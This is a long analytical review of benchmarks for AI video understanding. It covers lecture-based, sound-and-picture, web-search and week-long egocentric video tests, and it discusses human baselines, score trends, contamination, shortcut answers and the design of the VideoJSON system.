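| GPT-4o | 47% | 55.7% | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 55.7% | 11.4% |

On this reading, the models started ahead of the students and learned less. Claude could have got about 90% of its adaptation score without the lecture. The students' gain may be slightly inflated, since they saw each question twice and had more time to think.

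Another problem is that a model may have been trained on some of the questions. Hu and colleagues took the adaptation questions in science, engineering, medicine and business from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two public collections of college exam questions about images.

The best score in ByteDance's list is now 88.1%, well above the students' score. Models may have become better at learning from lectures, or they may know more before they start. Only a new run without the videos would show which. The second explanation is at least as likely, because more training adds knowledge whether or not a model gets better at watching.

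*MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, excludes lectures. It uses footage that takes specialist knowledge to interpret, such as a chemical reaction whose stages show only as a change of colour or a solid forming in the liquid. Annotators picked concepts from textbooks in 27 subjects, found short videos that illustrate them (51 seconds on average) and wrote 3,000 questions. They removed the sound and avoided videos with much on-screen text, to keep speech and captions from explaining what is happening.

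Here the human baseline depends heavily on whether people can look things up. Five people, including two of the researchers, answered 120 questions. They averaged 49.7% from memory and 86.8% when allowed to use textbooks and the internet. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, between the two human scores, and OpenAI's o1 was the best of the models. Zhao and colleagues compare GPT-4o with the higher human score, which seems reasonable for judging whether a model could replace a specialist at work. But most of the 37-point gap between the human scores reflects missing knowledge, since the people had already seen the videos.

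Small models have caught up with the early scores on both tests. *VideoSearcher* (2026) lists 69.3% on MMVU and 65.7% on Video-MMMU for Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same in January 2025, but the two sets of results may not cover exactly the same questions.

### Sound and picture together

Most of the tests described so far can be answered without sound. *OmniVideoBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was designed to have questions that need both sound and picture. In one example, the question is where a poster hangs relative to the person who deployed "Culein-Anbar". Several people are in the room, so the viewer has to find the poster by eye, identify the person by ear when he says "I deployed Culein-Anbar at the last second", and then look again to see that the poster is on the wall behind him. Gemini 2.0 Flash incorrectly chose the left wall.

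The team started with about 2,500 questions on videos of up to half an hour. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash try each question with only the sound or only the picture, and removed those it could answer with a plausible explanation. They then used a language model without access to the video to help find questions whose wording revealed the answer. After a final human check, 1,000 questions on 628 videos remained.

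People scored 82.7% with no time limit. The best model at release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro has since reached 61.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on music, scoring 38.5% compared with 61.7% on speech. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.8% on music. Only 91 questions depend on music, so each music score has a standard error of about five points, but a 14-point rise on the same questions is probably real.

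*LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to longer videos. Its 275 videos last from 10 to 90 minutes, with an average of 34, and all 1,014 questions have four options. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.8%. The best open model that can process sound, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 35.8%, and most of the others scored below 35%. Qwen3-VL-30B, which processes only the images, scored 36.3%, so sound gave the open models no advantage.

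To see why, Tao and colleagues gave several models the picture alone, then the picture with a transcript of the speech, then the picture with the original sound.

| Model | Picture only | With transcript | With sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 35.1% | 42.2% | 35.8% |
| Ming-Omni-2.0-100B | 33.6% | 40.5% | 34.6% |

The two open models gained about seven points when given a transcript but almost nothing when given the audio. They can evidently combine speech with pictures to some extent when the speech is transcribed, so their low scores come largely from trouble processing a long soundtrack. Gemini 3 Flash gained more from the audio than from the transcript, presumably because a transcript omits tone of voice, music and noises.

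The first column also gives some reason to doubt the test. Tao and colleagues used a Gemini model to find questions that could be answered from one source alone, and had annotators rewrite or delete them. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 46.2% without sound, where chance is 25%, so about 60% of its above-chance score did not require the sound. The test remains useful because the silent run shows how much to subtract, but a score of 59% doesn't mean that a model solved 59% of the questions by combining sight and hearing.

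Tao and colleagues also sorted 153 of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes by hand. They attributed 34% to perception (more often of sound than of images), 23.5% to reasoning, and 19.6% to looking or listening in the wrong place. Only 19% came from failing to connect sound with images, although the questions were designed around that ability.

### Evidence outside the video: VideoGAIA

In the newest tests, the video doesn't contain the answer. *Video-Browser* (2025) introduced 210 questions that require both a video and the open web. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of models so far in *VideoGAIA*, testing 20 models on 271 tasks.

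In one task, the model has to give the engine size of a red Honda motorcycle from a short video that shows only part of it, including an engine casing marked "Made in Japan" and an RC Valve. Seed 2.0 Pro searched the web and found that two motorcycles, the CR125 and the CR250, have that valve. It looked at the video again and found no legible marking. A second search showed that their exhaust pipes have different shapes. It then returned to the video, recognized the CR250's pipe, and correctly answered 249 cc. Claude Opus 4.8 read a blurred patch as "MAX 125 cc" and stopped there, although it mentioned the glare in its notes.

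Language models wrote the tasks from a pool of 100,000 public videos. Zhang and colleagues rejected any task that Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve from the video alone, that GPT-5.5 could solve from web pages alone, or that any of three strong models could answer without tools. Human reviewers kept 271 of the 847 remaining tasks. The videos average 35 seconds.

Every model received 20 frames, and could then search the web, open a page, or request up to 20 more frames from part of the video, for at most 40 steps. The models had no access to the sound. Seed 2.0 Pro scored highest, with 58.3%, followed by Qwen3.7-Plus with 56.1% and Kimi K3 with 54.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.9%. With 271 tasks, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the order of the leading models means little. Zhang and colleagues don't give a human score.

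Across 615 wrong answers from five models, misreading the video was the most common cause for every model (37% to 48%), ahead of failing to find the right page (20% to 31%). An early mistake about the video usually ruined the searches that followed.

GPT-5.5's reported tool use raises a question about the filtering. Each task is supposed to need at least two steps on the web, but GPT-5.5 made only 262 tool calls in total, fewer than one per task, and still answered 144 tasks correctly. Those calls could cover two steps for at most 131 tasks, so at least 13 of its right answers took fewer steps than the design requires. The true number is probably much higher, since some calls must have gone to tasks it got wrong. GPT-5.5 was also one of the three models that had failed these tasks without tools, which suggests that a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a task needs research.

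### Right answers without the evidence

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *GroundedVDR* to exclude questions that a model can answer without using most of the video, either from memory or by recognizing one object and searching for its name. They gave each candidate question to several models without web access, both with and without the video, and to a single search agent that had the web but no video. They collected several answers each time, because a single right answer can reveal a shortcut. When a model succeeded, reviewers read its reply to judge whether it had found a shortcut or been lucky. The team removed 24% of the candidates and released 100 questions.

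A system must submit its answer along with the relevant stretches of video and quotations from web pages as evidence. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then checks this evidence against the facts the annotators marked as necessary.

| System | Right answer | All the video evidence | All the web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 21% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58% | 26% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 24% | 4% |
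| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% | 15% | 1% |

Human experts answered 90% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the required web evidence for 39 questions but answered only 24 wrong overall, so it got at least 15 right without supplying any.

This doesn't prove that it guessed, because a system can use a page without quoting it. People didn't document everything either, supplying on average 63% of the required web facts per question, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between people and models is much wider for evidence than for answers, but part of it reflects how carefully each documented the work.

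Another weakness of the set-up is that only an instruction may have kept the systems from using the correct answers. They were told to read only the question and the video details from the annotation record, but the record they received may still have contained other fields, such as the correct answer. The low evidence scores suggest that the systems mostly followed the instruction, since copying the annotations would have produced far higher scores.

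### Comparing the four approaches

| Benchmark | What it adds | People | Best model at release | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | Reasoning steps | 92.5% | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Video-MMMU | Expert knowledge | 74.4% | 65.8% | 88.1% |
| OmniVideoBench | Sound | 82.7% | 58.9% | 61.8% |
| LVOmniBench | Sound, longer videos | | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| VideoGAIA | Web search | None reported | 58.3% | 58.3% |
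| GroundedVDR | Web search | 90% | 76% | 76% |

Scores have risen fastest on Video-MMMU, where a model can improve without getting better at understanding video. MINERVA scores have risen the next fastest, by 13 points in 16 months. OmniVideoBench scores have changed by only three points, but that compares just two generations of Gemini, and few other strong models accept sound. The web search tests are at most a few months old.

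Knowledge, sound and web access are easier to test than reasoning steps because researchers can hide the lecture, mute the soundtrack or block the search engine and see how far the score falls. They can't remove the reasoning steps from a MINERVA question, so its team had to pay people to write out 1,515 traces, which a grader has to interpret.

The web tests add the most new sources of error. A score depends on the search tool, the limit on steps and the program that connects the model to its tools, as well as on the model. On VideoGAIA, 13% of GPT-5.5's errors came from operating the tools incorrectly, mostly through malformed commands. Liang and colleagues ran Claude, GPT and Qwen models on different platforms, so they describe their results as scores for a model and platform together. Web pages also change, and one that held the answer in September may be gone a year later. The questions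 are now online too, so a search engine may lead a future model to a discussion of the test.

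## Questions about days and weeks of video

A camera running nonstop for a week would produce 604,800 frames at one frame per second. At 66 tokens per frame, Google's low-resolution setting, that is about 40 million tokens, or forty times a million-token window. Real recordings are shorter because people sleep and take the camera off. In *EgoLife*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept about 44 hours of video per person from one week, which is still more than ten million tokens at the same rate.

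A model can sample fewer frames, but 1,024 frames spread evenly over 44 hours are about two and a half minutes apart. Converting the video to text helps more, but the text is also long. *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the captions of a week-long video at over a million tokens and those of a month-long video at several million.

Most systems therefore store notes before any question arrives, then search them for each question. Google's agentic processing also searches, but it loads parts of the video, whereas many of these systems answer from text alone. The scores of systems that use notes depend mainly on what they store and how well they search it.

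### One house, three tests

For EgoLife, six volunteers lived together for a week to prepare an Earth Day party, wearing camera glasses for about eight hours a day. They shopped, cooked, rehearsed music and decorated the house. When people spent too long lying down and watching TikTok, the organizers gently prompted them to do something else, so the week was probably a little livelier than an ordinary one. The organizers also collected the glasses every three hours to copy the data, which left gaps of about an hour in the recordings.

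EgoLifeQA has 500 multiple-choice questions per person. They cover objects ("Where are the scissors, and who used them last?"), past events, habits, relationships between people, and things to do next, such as buying a pen when the ink is low. GPT-4o drafted about 100,000 candidates per person from captions of the footage, and annotators used these to find and write the final questions. Every question needs information from at least five minutes earlier, and two thirds need information from more than two hours earlier. *EgoCITE* (2026) counts 2,905 questions with four options each and classifies 76% as time-dependent based on keywords such as "yesterday" and "weekend".

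Most published scores cover only the 500 questions for one participant, Jake. In 2025, Yang and colleagues' best result with machine-written captions was 36.9%, where chance is 25%. Their own system's score rose from 36.0% to 45.5% when they gave it captions based on human narration, so better captions helped even with the same search method. By November 2026, Zhang and colleagues had reached 77.6%.

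In *Ego-R1*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) thought EgoLifeQA required too little visual reasoning, so they built Ego-R1-Bench from the same recordings. People wrote some of the questions. Models drafted the others from transcripts and captions, and annotators then selected and checked those drafts. Jake's part of the benchmark has only 50 questions.

The third test on this footage is harder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoMemReason*, wanted questions that nobody could answer from a single moment. Their 500 questions are of six kinds:

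- following an object through its changes, such as a bowl that moves from the counter to the sink and then to the dining table
- counting how many different things of one kind have appeared
- putting events from different days in order
- identifying an event from clues such as the place and time of day
- inferring where someone usually does something
- predicting what someone will do next from their routine

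A question needs 5.1 separate pieces of video on average. The team also reports an average temporal certificate of 25.9 hours, but they use the term for all the video someone would have to search, while EgoSchema used it only for the footage needed to confirm the answer.

GPT-5 captioned the footage, and GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from the captions. Reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each question that was kept, and left only 11% of the questions they reviewed unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.6% with sampled frames, the best result at release. It scored 20.4% from the text alone, close to the chance level of 16.8%.

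### MM-Lifelong: a game, a week and 51 days

*Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hours of footage from the time between the first clip and the last. Its benchmark, MM-Lifelong, has three parts: a 23.6-hour playthrough of a video game (Day), 51.9 hours of EgoLife footage (Week), and 105.6 hours of a streamer's live broadcasts over 51 days (Month). Much of the streamer's life during those 51 days happens off camera.

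The 1,289 questions require short written answers. Some concern a single detail, such as the moment the camera dropped. Others combine moments far apart in the video, such as every time the streamer sings a certain song on a subway in different cities. Counting questions are the largest group, at 24%. Annotators marked the evidence for each answer by hand.

Three people who had not written the questions answered them with full access to the video and averaged 88.5%. They did worst on the Month part (82.7%) and best on the Day part (98.7%). The best automated system, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 42.3%. Without the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same with 32,000 tokens of input (31.6%) as with a million (31.7%).

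Codex also matched the annotators' evidence times better than the people did (52.3 against 38.4 on an overlap measure using five-minute blocks). The annotators' times may not be the only valid evidence, or the people may have recorded theirs carelessly.

The other high scores in the table come from *VideoJSON* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose system answers questions using text records of the video.

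| Test | Footage | Questions | People | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoLifeQA | EgoLife, about 44 hours per person | 3,000, of which most papers use 500 | None reported | 77.6% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Ego-R1-Bench | EgoLife | 50 for Jake | None reported | 80.0% (Guo and colleagues) |
| EgoMemReason | EgoLife | 500 | None reported | 52.2% (Guo and colleagues) |
| MM-Lifelong | Game, EgoLife and live broadcasts, 181 hours | 1,289 | 88.5% | 42.3 (Chen and colleagues) |

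Guo and colleagues also report scores of 48 to 65 on the parts of MM-Lifelong, but under older scoring rules. They had GPT-5 grade each answer from 0 to 5, counted a 4 or 5 as right and a 3 as half right, and gave no credit for lower grades. Chen and colleagues now average the grades and use a separate marking guide for each question. The change in rules can affect scores greatly. WorldMM, an earlier system, scored 31.4 on the Week part in Guo and colleagues' comparison and 16.2 in Chen and colleagues', though the two runs may also have used different models.

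### How VideoJSON works

VideoJSON prepares its store once for each collection of video:

1. It cuts the video into one-minute clips.
2. A captioning model receives 60 frames from each clip and a transcript of the speech.
3. The model writes one record in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. The fields include a detailed description, events with their start and end seconds, people and objects, places, actions, speech and on-screen text.

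Forty-four hours of video give about 2,650 records. The model writes each one without seeing the others, so the work can run in parallel.

To answer a question, a coding agent writes short programs that search the records. Suppose the question is "What did I usually do after dinner this week?" The first program lists the day and end time of every event whose description mentions dinner. The second prints the records that follow each dinner, whether or not they contain the word "dinner". A third can count the days on which a likely activity, such as playing cards, appears. The agent reads each result before writing the next program, and must answer within 30 model calls. It never sees the video, and for the EgoLife tests it can read only records from before the time of the question.

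The earlier system, MAGIC-Video, has a more elaborate store. *Bridging Modalities, Spanning Time* (2026) describes it as a graph that links captions, video clips, names and facts, along with chains of related events. A fixed search procedure follows the links, and a model decides whether to search again or answer.

Guo and colleagues ran both systems with the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to do the searching and answering.

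| Test | MAGIC-Video | VideoJSON | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoLifeQA (500 questions) | 70.4 | 77.4 | 7.0 points |
| Ego-R1-Bench (50 questions) | 58.0 | 78.0 | 20.0 points |
| MM-Lifelong, Week (200 questions) | 35.0 | 59.75 | 24.75 points |

The gain on Ego-R1-Bench amounts to only ten questions, so its true size is uncertain. But over five runs, VideoJSON's lowest score on each test was above MAGIC-Video's. With a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-Flash, VideoJSON scored 65.8 on EgoLifeQA, below MAGIC-Video's 68.6, so the simpler design does better on that test only if the agent is good at writing searches.

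VideoJSON beat the best earlier system on EgoMemReason, Gemini 3 Flash, by 12.6 points, or 63 questions. Most of that lead came from the 100 ordering questions, where VideoJSON got 86 right and Gemini 3 Flash got 36. Each record includes its time, so the agent can easily put events in order once it has found them. VideoJSON got only 32% on counting, while Molmo2, a small model working from frames, had scored 50%. Counting objects from records is hard because two records that mention a white bowl don't show whether it was the same bowl.

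### How much the search matters

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a search finds the evidence. They ranked all of EgoLifeQA's captions in four ways and gave the top 100 from each ranking to the same answering model. Keyword matching found the marked evidence for 54% of the questions, and the answering model got 65.2% right. Their preferred method, a "decision model" that scores each caption's relevance without writing any text, found the evidence for 75%, and the answering model got 72.6% right.

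If the model's accuracy depends only on whether the search found the evidence, these two results imply that it is right about 81% of the time with the evidence and 46% without it. This estimate fits the two other methods to within two points. It also implies that perfect search would add only about nine points to the 72.6%. The 46% is far above chance and close to the 48.6% that GPT-5 scores from frames sampled evenly over the recording. Some answers probably appear in more than one place, and others may be easy to guess from the options.

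Finding the evidence matters more on EgoMemReason. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the clips needed for each question, its score rose from 39.6% to 67.2%, but it still answered about a third of the questions incorrectly.

### What changes VideoJSON's score

Guo and colleagues changed one part of VideoJSON at a time and tested each version on 200 questions from each of four sets. The last column is the average across the four sets.

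| Version | EgoLifeQA | Week | Day | Month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.00 | 59.75 | 64.75 | 49.50 | 63.25 |
| With hourly summaries | 78.50 | 59.75 | 64.50 | 51.75 | 63.63 |
| With a decision model as an extra tool | 77.00 | 58.50 | 66.25 | 52.25 | 63.50 |
| With access to the video | 77.00 | 60.50 | 67.25 | 53.75 | 64.63 |
| Descriptions only, no other fields | 77.50 | 52.00 | 66.50 | 45.00 | 60.25 |
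| Keyword search instead of programs | 64.50 | 52.50 | 49.75 | 43.25 | 52.50 |
| MAGIC-Video's store instead of the records | 71.50 | 50.25 | 27.00 | 47.50 | 49.06 |

Replacing either the records or the programs lowers the average by more than ten points. The three additions change it by less than 1.5 points. The small effect of hourly summaries is expected because they contain nothing that the minute records lack. Access to the video provides everything the records left out, but it added only 1.4 points and more than doubled the cost per question.

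People with the full video got between 83% and 99% of MM-Lifelong's questions right, while VideoJSON scored between 48 and 65. The scoring rules differ, but a gap that wide means the system still misses a lot of information in the video, so the records probably don't preserve nearly everything the questions need.

Another explanation is that the questions rarely concern details that captions omit. This is likely for EgoLifeQA, whose candidate questions came from captions, so a detail that no caption mentioned, such as which hand someone used to open a jar, had little chance of becoming a question. EgoMemReason has the same weakness. MM-Lifelong's annotators worked by hand, and access to the video helped only on its three parts (by 0.75, 2.5 and 4.25 points), while EgoLifeQA lost two points. This fits the idea that caption-based questions favour caption-based systems, although with 200 questions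 per set the differences could be chance.

The agent may also fail to use the video when it should. A record gives no sign that it has omitted a detail, so the agent has to guess when to check the video. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-Flash looked at the video for only 16% to 30% of MM-Lifelong questions. After they trained it on 64 worked examples from an unrelated livestream, it looked for 44% to 58%, and its scores rose by 3 to 8 points. Some of that gain may come from better searching of the text. Even so, giving a model access to the video is a weak test of how much the video could improve its answers.

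### A test that would separate the explanations

A more direct test would remove the need to search for the evidence. Researchers would give a model the marked evidence for each question as video, then give the same model only the text records of those minutes. The difference in accuracy would show how much the text loses. Wang and colleagues already ran half of this test with the evidence clips, and the other half needs only the matching captions. To check whether the existing questions favor text, researchers would repeat both runs on questions written by people who had watched the footage and never seen a caption.

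The nearest existing test is *CapMem* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,000 human-written, four-option questions about 75 first-person videos, some of them from EgoLife. The questions and options are full of fine details of objects, positions and actions. Each model answers once from the video frames and once from captions it wrote itself. Without frames or captions, the models scored between 25.6% and 30.9%.

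On videos of up to 20 minutes, models generally did worse with captions than with frames. On longer videos, 10 of the 12 models did better with captions of 30-second stretches. Part of this advantage came from the captions covering every frame, while models given frames directly received at most 768. When Liang and colleagues used the same frames for both methods with six Qwen models, captions still led by 3.2 points on the longer videos. These models apparently have more trouble processing hundreds of images at once than working from an incomplete description.

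Letting models use the captions to find a moment and then check the frames raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points. That is the largest gain for any model, so it is not directly comparable with VideoJSON's average gain of 1.4. But it suggests that returning to the video helps more when people write questions about visual details, and that VideoJSON's gain was small partly because of its questions. CapMem's videos last an hour at most, so the same comparison has yet to be made on a week of footage, where the agent would first have to find the right minute.
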